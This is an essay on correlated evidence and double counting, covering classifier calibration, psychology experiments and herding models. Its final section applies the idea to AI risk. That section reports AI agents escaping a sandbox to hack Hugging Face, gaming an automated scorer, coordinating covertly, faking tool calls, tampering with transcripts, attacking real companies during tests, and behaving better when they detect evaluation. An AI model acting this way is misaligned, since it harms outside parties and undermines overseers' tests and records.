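The last two patients both get 100% only because no healthy patient in this tiny sample had a score that high, which shows the danger of using so few cases. Platt scaling partly reduces this problem by using targets below 100% for patients with the disease and above 0% for the others. The targets depend on how many patients are in each group. With four of each, they are 83% and 17%.

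Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested both repairs on samples of 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling worked better below about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the learning method. From 1,000 cases on, isotonic regression was always at least as good. Naive Bayes improved at almost every sample size, and with more data it improved more under isotonic regression.

Boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after calibration. Naive Bayes was still not among the best methods. Calibration changes the probability assigned to each score, but it can't recover information that the score has lost.

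### A sigmoid on the right scale

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana concluded that a sigmoid is the wrong shape for correcting naive Bayes, but this depends on whether the sigmoid is fitted to the probabilities or to the log-odds. A sigmoid fitted to the log-odds can undo double counting, as in the example of the news stories, but one fitted to the probabilities can't take the shape needed to correct naive Bayes.

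For the program that counts everything three times, the Platt curve that correctly maps 50% to 50% and 99% to 82% turns a stated 90% into 78%, when the right answer is 68%. The curve also never rises above 83%, though a stated 99.9999% should become 99%.

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, found a family of curves that can correct this kind of error. They assumed that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The corrected odds for a score s are then:

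$$\text{corrected odds} = e^{c} \times \frac{s^{a}}{(1-s)^{b}}$$

If a and b are equal, the formula raises the naive odds to the power a and multiplies them by a constant, which is the same as fitting a sigmoid to the log-odds. If they differ, the formula can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts. When a, b and the constant all equal 1, the formula doesn't change the scores. Platt scaling has no setting that does this, so it can make probabilities that were already correct less accurate.

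Kull and colleagues use double counting as their simplest example. If naive Bayes receives k copies of one calibrated feature and the prior odds are even, setting a and b to 1/k and c to 0 recovers the correct probability. This correction resembles the early power correction for diagnosis programs, except that the power is fitted to known outcomes.

Kull and colleagues tested beta calibration with naive Bayes on 41 data sets. It was significantly better than Platt scaling in both squared error and log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It also beat isotonic regression in log-loss, while the two were about equal in squared error. Log-loss becomes infinite when a method gives 0% to something that then happens, so it heavily penalises the kind of mistake isotonic regression makes when it has few cases. Kull and colleagues point out that beta calibration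 has an advantage on log-loss because it is fitted to minimise it.

### The same order, a different choice

A strictly increasing map keeps scores in the same order when it converts them to probabilities. The AUC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change. Beta calibration and Platt scaling are normally strictly increasing, but isotonic regression and binning can create ties, as with the three patients who all ended up at 33%.

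A correction that keeps cases in the same order can still move a case across the cut-off. Suppose every patient has prior odds of 1 to 10 and a program counts all its evidence twice. The correct odds are then 0.32 times the square root of the program's odds. The factor of 0.32 is needed because the square root also weakens the prior, which the program counted only once.

| True likelihood ratio | Naive Bayes | After the repair |
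|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 62% | 29% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% |

The three patients stay in the same order, but the disease is no longer the more likely hypothesis for the second. In this case the repair corrects both the probability and the choice. A badly fitted constant would instead turn a right choice into a wrong one.

An increasing map from scores to probabilities cannot correct the order of cases. When a program counts symptom A twice and symptom C once, it can rank a patient with only A above a patient with only C, even if the patient with C is more likely to be ill. Beta calibration would keep them in that order, and isotonic regression could at best give them the same probability.

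With more than two hypotheses, the repair can also change their order. Platt scaling and isotonic regression handle only two classes, so researchers usually split a larger problem into yes-or-no questions, repair the probability for each one and combine the results. Each hypothesis then has its own map from original to repaired probability. If past outcomes show that the program overestimates the probability of hypothesis X more than that of hypothesis Y, the repair can move Y ahead of X, even though each map is increasing.

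### Three clinical models in 2026

In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) report both how well naive Bayes ranks cases and how well calibrated its probabilities are. They wanted a model that a doctor could work through with a printed table and a calculator. For each continuous measurement, such as blood glucose, they chose the threshold most strongly associated with the disease and recorded only whether the patient was above it. They tested the models on patients whose data had not been used to fit them.

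The calibration slope measures overconfidence. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict the true log-odds from the stated ones. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of one half means that the stated log-odds are about twice as large as they should be. The last column of the table shows how many patients have the disease when the model gives a probability of 90%, calculated from the slope and intercept of each line.

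| Data set | Patients | AUC | Slope before / after beta calibration | Squared error before / after | Observed frequency at a stated 90%, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.800 | 0.529 / 0.825 | 0.182 / 0.172 | 71% / 85% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.984 | 0.162 / 0.843 | 0.051 / 0.043 | 55% / 85% |
| Heart disease | 918 | 0.919 | 0.495 / 0.967 | 0.117 / 0.108 | 76% / 89% |

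The breast cancer model ranked patients best and was by far the most overconfident, with log-odds about six times too large. Its 30 cell measurements include the average and "worst" values of radius, perimeter and area, so it counts size at least six times. If all 30 measurements were equally strong, the factor 1 + (n − 1)r would give an error this large at an average correlation of only 0.18.

Overlap may not be the only cause. Choosing the threshold that works best on the training patients makes each measurement look somewhat stronger than it is, which also lowers the slope.

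Squared error alone would have been misleading. The breast cancer model had the lowest squared error of the three before the repair because nearly all its extreme probabilities favored the correct diagnosis. Averages can also mislead. The heart disease model's mean predicted probability was 55.3%, and exactly 55.3% of the patients had the disease, yet its log-odds were about twice as large as they should have been.

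Two of the three slopes were still well below 1 after the repair. Garcia and colleagues fitted each beta curve to the same patients they had used to train the model. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana warn against this, because a model looks better on its own training data than on new cases. Zadrozny and Elkan also reused their training data, and thought naive Bayes fits too few numbers for this to matter. But they had 95,412 people, while Garcia and colleagues had fewer than a thousand patients in each data set.

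### Cases with known outcomes

All these repairs require cases whose outcomes are already known. It doesn't take many to detect severe overconfidence. If the newspaper reader gives 99.6% to ten separate hypotheses that each deserve 75%, there is a 94% chance that at least one is false. If 99.6% were the right probability, only about one such hypothesis in 244 would be false. Estimating how much to correct takes more cases. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found some benefit from calibrating naive Bayes with a few dozen cases, but isotonic regression became reliable only with about a thousand.

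The cases also have to be of the same kind, because a repair corrects the average error at each score. Suppose a program starts from even odds of disease and gives two patients odds of 81 to 1. The first patient has four independent symptoms, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, so 81 to 1 is correct. The second has one such symptom that the program counts four times, so the correct odds are 3 to 1. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, 87% of patients with this score have the disease, and a perfect repair gives both patients 87%. That is calibrated across all patients with this score, but too low for the first, whose correct probability is about 99%, and too high for the second, whose correct probability is 75%.

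A one-off question has no earlier cases from which to learn a correction, and its outcome comes too late to help. A forecaster could borrow a correction from other questions, such as those in their own record, but it would be right only if the evidence on those questions overlapped to the same degree. If the newspaper reader learned his correction on questions where he had counted everything twice, he would take the square root of his 243 to 1 odds, which would lower his probability from 99.6% to 94%. His five articles are all about one test, so they support only 75%.

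## People who double count: experiments and models from 1973 to 2026

Psychologists and economists have found real people making much the same mistake as the hypothetical newspaper reader who counts one test five times. In one of the earliest experiments, overlapping evidence made people more confident when it should have made them less confident.

### Two aptitude tests that agree

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) argued that people trust a prediction more when the evidence behind it is consistent. For example, people predict a B average more confidently from two Bs than from an A and a C. But overlapping measurements also tend to agree, so they can raise confidence without adding much information.

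Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted college performance equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated with each other and those in the other pair were not. The scores matched this description. Participants were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whatever grade they predicted.

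They had this the wrong way round. If two tests each have a correlation of v with grades and a correlation of r with each other, the share of the variation in grades that they explain together is:

$$R^2 = \frac{2v^2}{1+r}$$

If each test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, one test alone explains 25% of the variation in the outcome. Two uncorrelated tests together explain 50%, but two tests that have a correlation of 0.8 with each other explain only 28%, so the second adds little.

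Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of unfounded confidence the illusion of validity. Their comparison shows that confidence moved in the wrong direction, but they didn't check it against how often the predictions were right, so we can't tell how far off it was. The participants knew that one pair was correlated but still didn't allow for the overlap.

### Guessing what is in the container

Most later experiments measured people's estimates instead of their confidence. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid students at the University of Bonn to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average but typically off by about half the true number.

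One group of students saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three reports, which gave the average of A and B, of A and C, and of A and D. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could double each average and subtract 12 to recover the estimates of B, C and D. The best answer was the average of the four estimates, 7.75.

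A student who simply averages the four messages gets 9.88. This gives A a weight of 62.5% and the other computers 12.5% each, when each should have 25%. Enke and Zimmermann describe the students' answers with a number χ for naivety, which is 0 for the correct answer and 1 for complete double counting:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{correct estimate} + \frac{3}{8}\,\chi\,\left(A - \text{average of } B, C, D\right)$$

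The students did ten such tasks. The table shows five of them, with the median answer from each group.

| True number | Correct estimate | Complete double counting | Median, separate estimates | Median, overlapping reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.75 | 9.88 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 88 | 71.25 | 96.63 | 71.25 | 87.5 |
| 4,698 | 4,810 | 3,209 | 4,810 | 4,505 |
| 10,000 | 7,232 | 4,888 | 7,232 | 6,200 |
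| 46,422 | 38,911 | 25,625 | 38,886 | 30,277 |

The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction expected if students double count. The median answer of students with overlapping reports was between 19% and 86% of the way from the correct estimate to the estimate that complete double counting would produce. In the baseline version, these students earned about €2.70 less than the others, a difference of almost half of what students typically earned from their answers.

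Double counting sometimes brought the students closer to the truth, as it did in four of the ten tasks. In the first task, the container held 10 items, so the double-counted estimate of 9.88 was much better than the correct average of 7.75. Double counting pulls estimates too far towards whatever A reports, but it doesn't make them too high or too low on average. The correct average typically misses by about 25% of the true number, while the average of the overlapping messages misses by about 33%. A student who took those messages for four independent estimates would expect the smaller error, and so would be too sure of a worse answer.

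This kind of overlap can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the estimates for a second container are 8, 9, 9 and 10. Its correct estimate is 9, so it probably holds more than the first container, whose correct estimate is 7.75. Complete double counting gives 8.5 for the second container and 9.88 for the first. The ranking reverses because double counting repeats only A's estimate, just as the program counted one symptom twice and another once.

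### Two kinds of people, and what helped

In their online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report a median naivety of 0.68 for students with overlapping reports and 0.05 for those with separate estimates. These medians obscure a large difference between individuals, since most students either allowed for the overlap almost completely or almost entirely ignored it.

Students with better school grades and scores on a reasoning test double counted less, but effort made little difference. Tripling the payments made students spend longer on the tasks without reducing the error. Students who took longer did slightly better, but even if the extra time caused the improvement, a fully naive student would need about four more minutes per task to reach the correct answer. Students who got it roughly right took only 2.2 minutes in total.

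In a smaller version of the problem, with only two computers and one report that gave the average of A and B, median naivety fell to zero. But this version was very easy, because the report was the correct answer and students only had to copy it.

Enke and Zimmermann then kept the two computers but added two more messages. One repeated A's estimate, and the other mixed A's and B's estimates three to one. Participants could still copy the correct answer, but average naivety rose by 0.34, almost as much as overlap had raised it in the main experiment. The extra messages added no information and required no new arithmetic, so they only made it harder to notice that all the messages came from two estimates.

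In another version, each student did five tasks with separate estimates and five with overlapping reports, and knew which kind each task was. Average naivety in the overlapping tasks was 0.29, compared with 0.54 for students who saw only overlapping reports. Students who saw only separate estimates, and so had nothing to double count, averaged 0.24. Seeing both kinds of task therefore removed most of the error, so the students could evidently do the arithmetic once they saw it was needed.

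Feedback helped much less. In a further experiment, students traded assets whose value they had to estimate from overlapping reports. They hardly improved, even though they learned the true value and their own profits or losses after each round. Prices were too high when double counting made the students too optimistic and too low when it made them too pessimistic. These distorted prices suggest that students who double counted didn't doubt their estimates enough to trade cautiously and let the others set the price.

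These tasks are artificial, but Enke and Zimmermann found signs of the same error with real newspaper articles about economic forecasts. A German research institute had published its own forecast and also contributed to a joint one, and readers didn't fully account for the overlap.

### Learning to sort plankton

In *The Assumption of Class-Conditional Independence in Category Learning*, Jarecki, Meder and Nelson (2013) tested whether people assume conditional independence from the start or only fail to notice when it doesn't hold. They designed a task that nobody could learn while keeping this assumption. Thirty people sorted pictures of artificial plankton into species A and B and were told the right answer after each one. The plankton differed in three features (eye, tail and claw), each with two versions, coded here as 1 and 0. Specimens with three 1s or three 0s belonged to A, and those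 with a single 1 belonged to B. No specimen had exactly two 1s.

| Features coded 1 | Share of specimens | True species | Probability of A assuming independence | Average viewings needed to get five right in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 39% | A | 91% | 10.4 |
| None | 28% | A | 33% | 15.8 |
| One (three types) | 11% each | B | 58% | 11.4 to 11.5 |

A naive Bayes classifier given the exact frequencies would correctly classify only the specimens with three 1s. Its accuracy would be 39%, compared with 67% for always answering A. As with the "exactly one of two features" rule, no weighted sum of the features gives the right answers.

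Everyone learned the task, after 391 pictures on average, so people can abandon the independence assumption. Specimens with three 0s were the hardest to learn, even though they were the second most common type. This is evidence that people began with the assumption, because it is most misleading for these specimens. Specimens with a single 1 should also have been harder than those with three 1s, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. Jarecki and her colleagues call the data mixed.

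Similarity could explain the same result. A specimen with three 0s differs in one feature from each of the three types that belong to the other species, while a specimen with three 1s differs from each of them in two. People who only compared each picture with ones they remembered would also find three 0s the most confusing, without assuming anything about independence.

Research on a related task suggests that people do use some of the correlations they know about, such as the one between being a Ferrari and being red. In *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari*, the Psychonomic Society describes work by Elizaveta Konovalova and Gaël Le Mens on how people guess an object's unseen features. A standard model of this assumes that features are independent within each category, and it fits people's answers poorly. Konovalova and Le Mens traced the poor fit to that assumption.

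The plankton learners may have corrected themselves when the traders did not because the learners got clearer feedback. Each combination of features always had the same answer, and the learners saw hundreds of examples. The traders received a noisy outcome after each round, and with only four estimates per container, double counting sometimes gives the better guess by luck.

### A crowd that follows its first member

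Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled what happens when people who double count also learn from one another. Each person in a sequence has some private evidence, sees the odds that everyone before them announced, and then announces their own. To be correct, each person should combine their own evidence with only the latest announcement, because it already includes all the earlier evidence.

In the model, naive herders instead treat every announcement as if it reflected only that person's private evidence. If s₁ is the first person's evidence in log-odds, s₂ the second person's, and so on, and the prior odds are even, the announcements are:

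$$\begin{aligned}
a_1 &= s_1 \\
a_2 &= s_2 + a_1 = s_1 + s_2 \\
a_3 &= s_3 + a_1 + a_2 = 2s_1 + s_2 + s_3 \\
a_4 &= s_4 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 4s_1 + 2s_2 + s_3 + s_4
\end{aligned}$$

The second person counts the first person's evidence once, and each later person counts it twice as often as the person before, so person k counts it 2ᵏ⁻² times. (Eyster and Rabin's general formula has 2ᵏ⁻¹, but their worked steps give 2ᵏ⁻².) The tenth person counts it 256 times and their own evidence once.

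Suppose a hypothesis is true, but the first person has evidence against it, with odds of 3 to 1. Everyone else has independent evidence for it, with odds of 2 to 1. The table shows the probability that each person should give the hypothesis and the probability that a naive herder gives it.

| Person | Correct probability | Naive herder's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
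| 3 | 57% | 31% |
| 4 | 73% | 16% |
| 5 | 84% | 4% |
| 6 | 91% | 0.15% |
| 7 | 96% | 0.0002% |

By the third person, the combined evidence favours the truth, but the naive herders have started to move towards the wrong answer. The seventh is almost certain of it, although six of the seven people had evidence for the right one. If the herders had counted everyone's evidence the same number of times, they would have been overconfident but right. They end up wrong because they count the first person's evidence far more often than the evidence against it.

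A misleading first signal does not always lead the group to the wrong answer. If the first person's evidence had favoured the wrong answer by only 1.5 to 1, the second person's would have outweighed it, and the same doubling would have made the group almost certain of the truth. In simulations of their main example, Eyster and Rabin found that naive herders became fully confident in the wrong answer 11% of the time. People who reasoned correctly in the same setting would always end up certain of the truth.

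The result depends on how much people can see of each other's reasoning. Eyster and Rabin also discuss diners who choose between two restaurants after seeing what earlier diners chose, but not how sure those diners were. Everyone starts out 51% confident that restaurant A is better, and each diner gets one private signal, all equally reliable. If the first diner picks A, the second does too, even with a signal for B, because the two diners' signals cancel and the initial 51% favors A. Everyone after that also picks A.

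In this case, naive and careful diners make the same choices but differ greatly in confidence. If each signal is right 60% of the time, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A careful diner who sees 100 people choose A knows that most of them were following the crowd. She counts at most two signals, which gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 in favor of A, so she knows it is quite possible that A is the wrong restaurant. A naive diner counts each choice as a separate signal and gets odds of about 400 million billion to 1.

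Groups that reason correctly can't often be both very confident and wrong. If they settle on the wrong restaurant 40% of the time, their average confidence can't be above 60%. Naive herding breaks this calibration and can even leave people worse off than if they had never seen anyone else's choices. In one version of the model, three people take turns forever and receive new private evidence every time. Each would eventually learn the truth alone, but watching the others can make all three certain of a falsehood. *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) repaired a gap in one of Eyster and Rabin's proofs without changing its conclusion.

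Eyster and Rabin admit that their model is extreme and that some of its predictions are wrong. It assumes that nobody allows for copying, whereas many of the Bonn students allowed for overlap almost perfectly. Enke and Zimmermann list several experiments on learning from others that found patterns consistent with double counting, and several that found less evidence of it.

### Voters who count one article twice

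Double counting can also improve a group's decision. *Correlation Neglect, Voting Behaviour and Information Aggregation* (Levy and Razin, 2015) models voters who choose between a left-wing and a right-wing policy. One policy is better for everyone, and each is equally likely to be the better one before any evidence comes in. But voters have political leanings, so they differ in how much evidence they need before voting against their own side.

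Each voter receives two signals, which are sometimes the same signal repeated. Suppose each signal is correct 70% of the time. A right-leaning voter who reads one article in favour of the left-wing policy should give that policy a 70% chance of being better. If the voter reads the article again under another headline and treats it as independent evidence, the odds rise from 2.3:1 to 5.4:1, a probability of 84%.

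Now suppose this voter will support the left only if its policy has at least a 75% chance of being better. The voter stays with the right after counting the article once, but switches after counting it twice. In both cases the voter thinks the left-wing policy is probably better, but only double counting raises that confidence to the 75% needed to change the vote. The voter's leaning has the same effect here as an opposing prior did in the earlier examples.

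This switch is a mistake for the individual voter, but it can help the electorate. Suppose 100 voters each see one article twice. Twenty always vote left and 20 always vote right. Of the other 60, 40 lean right and 20 lean left, and all 60 would switch after reading two independent articles for the other side, but not after one. The articles differ from voter to voter, so on average 70% of these 60 voters read one that supports the better policy.

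| Better policy | Votes for it if voters count correctly | Votes for it if they double count |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 40 | 62 |
| Right | 60 | 62 |

Voters who count correctly all vote by their leanings, so the right wins whichever policy is better. If they double count, the 60 persuadable voters follow their articles instead, and the better policy wins in either case.

Levy and Razin proved that double counting raises the vote for the better policy in both situations if neither side has too large a share of the persuadable voters. With signals that are right 70% of the time, each side must have between 30% and 70% of these voters. In the example, the left has a third, which is within that range.

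If this condition fails, double counting can turn a correct result into a wrong one. Suppose 45 voters always vote left, 15 always vote right, and the 40 persuadable voters all lean right. When the right-wing policy is better, it wins with 55 votes if the persuadable voters count correctly but loses with 43 if they double count. Levy and Razin argue that this is less of a danger when the whole electorate leans the same way, because a right-leaning electorate will usually choose the right-wing policy when it is better. Double counting then helps when the left-wing policy is better.

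The example also relies on voters reading different articles. If all 100 read the same one, the group has no more information than a single reader. The persuadable voters then all shift the same way, and the double counters choose the better policy only 70% of the time. This is still better than the voters who count correctly, who always elect the political right and so choose the better policy 50% of the time.

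Levy and Razin contrast their result with a model by Glaeser and Sunstein, in which the members of a group share their information before they decide. The group then acts like one person who double counts, and it can do worse than an individual deciding alone. In Levy and Razin's election, each voter exaggerates a different piece of evidence, so counting the votes averages out many of the errors, which it can't do when all the members of a group exaggerate the same evidence.

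## Where the evidence about AI risk overlaps

Double counting helped Levy and Razin's electorate partly because the voters read different articles, but people who follow AI risk mostly read about the same few events, models and arguments. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show what their sources share, and whether double counting them makes the risk look larger or smaller.

### One breach, two reports

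In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered both the same day. A reader could easily list OpenAI, METR and Redwood as three sources.

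METR and Redwood wrote a single report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, using transcripts and message records that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI writes in its own report that their assessment informed its analysis. If OpenAI's records were wrong or incomplete, both reports could contain the same error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

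The second report still adds evidence. Wijk and his colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts they had for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the transcripts recorded only slightly more than 90% of what those agents did there. Wijk and his colleagues also read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's report quotes almost none of it, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains.

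This matters most for motive. OpenAI calls the attack a by-product of the models' attempts to solve their test tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into giving them a pass. The agents also recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. For someone who has read OpenAI's report, Wijk and colleagues' report therefore adds little evidence about whether the breach happened, but a good deal about why the agents did it.

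The second report also has one possible source of error that affects many of its findings. There was far too much material to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. Its summaries may therefore be too charitable about deception, making the risk look smaller, or may exaggerate the agents' skill and coordination, making it look larger.

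### Seven hundred agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board, which OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their decisions were not independent, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of them were working on the same benchmark, ExploitGym. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs in ExploitGym can't be broken into in the way the task requires.

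The agents also influenced one another. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. Like the later members of Eyster and Rabin's herd, they were partly responding to what earlier agents had done.

If the hypothesis is that advanced models in general will attack outsiders to pass a test, the 700 agents are closer to one or two observations than to 700. Counting them separately makes the risk look larger. But they are strong evidence that copies of a model can coordinate on a large scale without anyone asking them to. That hypothesis is about agents influencing one another, so their influence doesn't need to be discounted.

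Earlier events overlap with this one too. Since May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving notes for one another in the software that supplied their program packages. OpenAI reports that the research model behind the July message board was trained during this period. The model could have learned the habit in training, so the May notes and the July board may not be independent cases of agents discovering that they could communicate.

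### One open connection at Irregular

Four AI companies disclosed break-ins that happened during tests run by Irregular, an Israeli firm that measures how well models can hack. Anthropic was the first to disclose such break-ins. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. A post quoted by Willison (2026) covers OpenAI's case, and The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s AI Goes Rogue and Hacks Another Company* covers Meta's. Google confirmed its case in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

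| Company and model | What the model did | How it treated the real target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that had the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Suspected that the internet was real, then decided it was simulated |
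| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| OpenAI, model not named | Exploited a website that had the same name as the fictional target | Mistook it for part of the test |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a weakness in another company's service | Meta promised details later |
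| Google, Gemini | Entered three companies' systems with a guessed password and with login details found online | Stopped each time, according to Google |

All these tests had an internet connection that should have been closed or controlled. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and says that the later disclosures all refer to the issue Anthropic had reported first. Google's case was not yet public then, but an Irregular spokesperson later said it was the same problem.

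Irregular and Anthropic don't fully agree about how much the incidents had in common. Anthropic writes that its three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios. The shared company name explains the Opus 4.7 case, OpenAI's case and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, one of Google's three break-ins. It doesn't explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Irregular has an interest in describing everything as one fault, and The Record quotes a critic who objects that outsiders can't check anything in Irregular's post.

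The four disclosures are only slightly stronger evidence about how safely the industry tests its models than one failure at one firm would be. Counting them separately makes the problem look more widespread, and their timing makes it look more sudden. The Google break-ins happened in May and the earliest of Anthropic's in April, but the disclosures came between late July and September, after OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to look and Irregular had told the affected companies. A chart of disclosures by date would show a surge even if the break-ins had been spread evenly over the year.

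The incidents are more informative as evidence about the models, because different companies trained the models and the models reacted differently. The incidents still overlap as evidence, because Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so a model could attack a real company without being willing to do real harm. The Opus 4.7 runs are harder to explain this way, because in all four the model eventually recognised that the target was real. But these were four runs of one model in one scenario, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from a comparison that was not designed as an experiment.

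Databases of AI incidents count such cases differently. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases into one entry. The AI Incident Database lists two of the Claude cases as separate incidents, with 16 reports each. A researcher checking whether such incidents were becoming more common would get very different totals from counting entries, incidents or reports.

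The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* describes two cases that don't share this cause. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents broke out of a closed environment. In the other case, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to its developers. Mythos 5 also published the malicious package at Irregular, so although the tester and setting were different, the two Mythos 5 cases are good evidence about that model and weaker evidence about AI models in general.

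### Many benchmarks, mostly one ability

Arguments about AI risk often start from how capable models are, which researchers measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

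Some of this agreement comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that have few results spread over a long period. But one number per model can summarise most of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension of general capability dominates the scores, and uses "Claudiness" to name what stands out once that dimension is removed.

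*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind Epoch's combined index. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, on the same scale:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The function σ is the S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 1, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A new benchmark result makes the estimate of C more precise, but the method doesn't treat it as a separate discovery. This is one published method that explicitly accounts for overlap when combining evidence about AI.

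Whether citing ten benchmarks is double counting depends on the hypothesis. If the question is which of two models is more capable, the benchmarks should agree, just as spelling errors and capital letters both point to spam. If the question is whether people will lose control of AI, most benchmarks matter only because they show how capable the models are. Someone who already knows how capable the models are learns little more about control from the tenth benchmark. When scores are rising, counting each benchmark separately makes a dangerous level of ability look closer and more certain than the evidence warrants. If progress stalled on all of them at once, counting them separately would have the opposite effect.

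Benchmarks may also share an error. *General capability* argues that they are substantially "endogenous to the models", meaning that the models partly shape the tests used to measure them. For example, designers may choose tasks that current models are just starting to manage, and developers may train models on similar tasks. Progress could then look faster on many benchmarks than it is in ordinary work.

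In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its forecast on more varied evidence: time horizons (the length of tasks models can complete), how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. All three tend to rise when models get better at programming, so they overlap. If programming ability turned out to be a poor guide to other kinds of work, all three could make the forecast too early.

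But these measures can also go wrong separately. Test tasks may be tidier than real ones, which would lengthen the measured time horizon without bringing in paying customers. A fashion for AI can raise revenue without affecting test results. Agreement between the three measures therefore rules out more errors than agreement between three benchmarks does. Using them together is double counting only if the forecaster treats them as three independent confirmations.

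### Clean tests with a common weakness

Overlap can also make AI look safer than it is. Developers run many tests to check whether a model deceives or sabotages its users. If the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better during tests, all its clean results become less reassuring for the same reason.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They measured it by how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The true figure could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. One training run can't show how common such a rise is in other models. The two organisations also found that models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested.

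Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model can recognise tests, in which case it passes all of them. Otherwise, each test catches it half the time. A safe model always passes. An unsafe model therefore has a 55% chance of passing any one test, so a single clean result favours safety by about 1.8 to 1. Multiplying ten such ratios gives almost 400 to 1. The correct ratio is just under 10 to 1, because an unsafe model that can recognise tests would pass all ten. More tests of the same kind cannot raise the ratio above 10 to 1.

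In the Irregular incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for parts of a test. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided that it was not on the real internet, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof of staging. Anthropic concludes that whether a model acts well can depend on whether it understands its situation. Confusion about what is real can therefore make clean test results less reassuring, and it can also make some break-ins weaker evidence against a model.

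Many safety results share another weakness because they rely on transcripts of what the model did. At least 20% of the Hugging Face agents in Wijk and colleagues' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, where the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But if a model could fake its transcripts well, every reassuring result based on them would lose value at the same time.

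### Experts who have read the same arguments

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. According to Hindustan Times, the recent series of AI break-ins prompted the call. A reader who has already accounted for the break-ins, and then becomes more worried because three executives are worried, counts part of the evidence twice.

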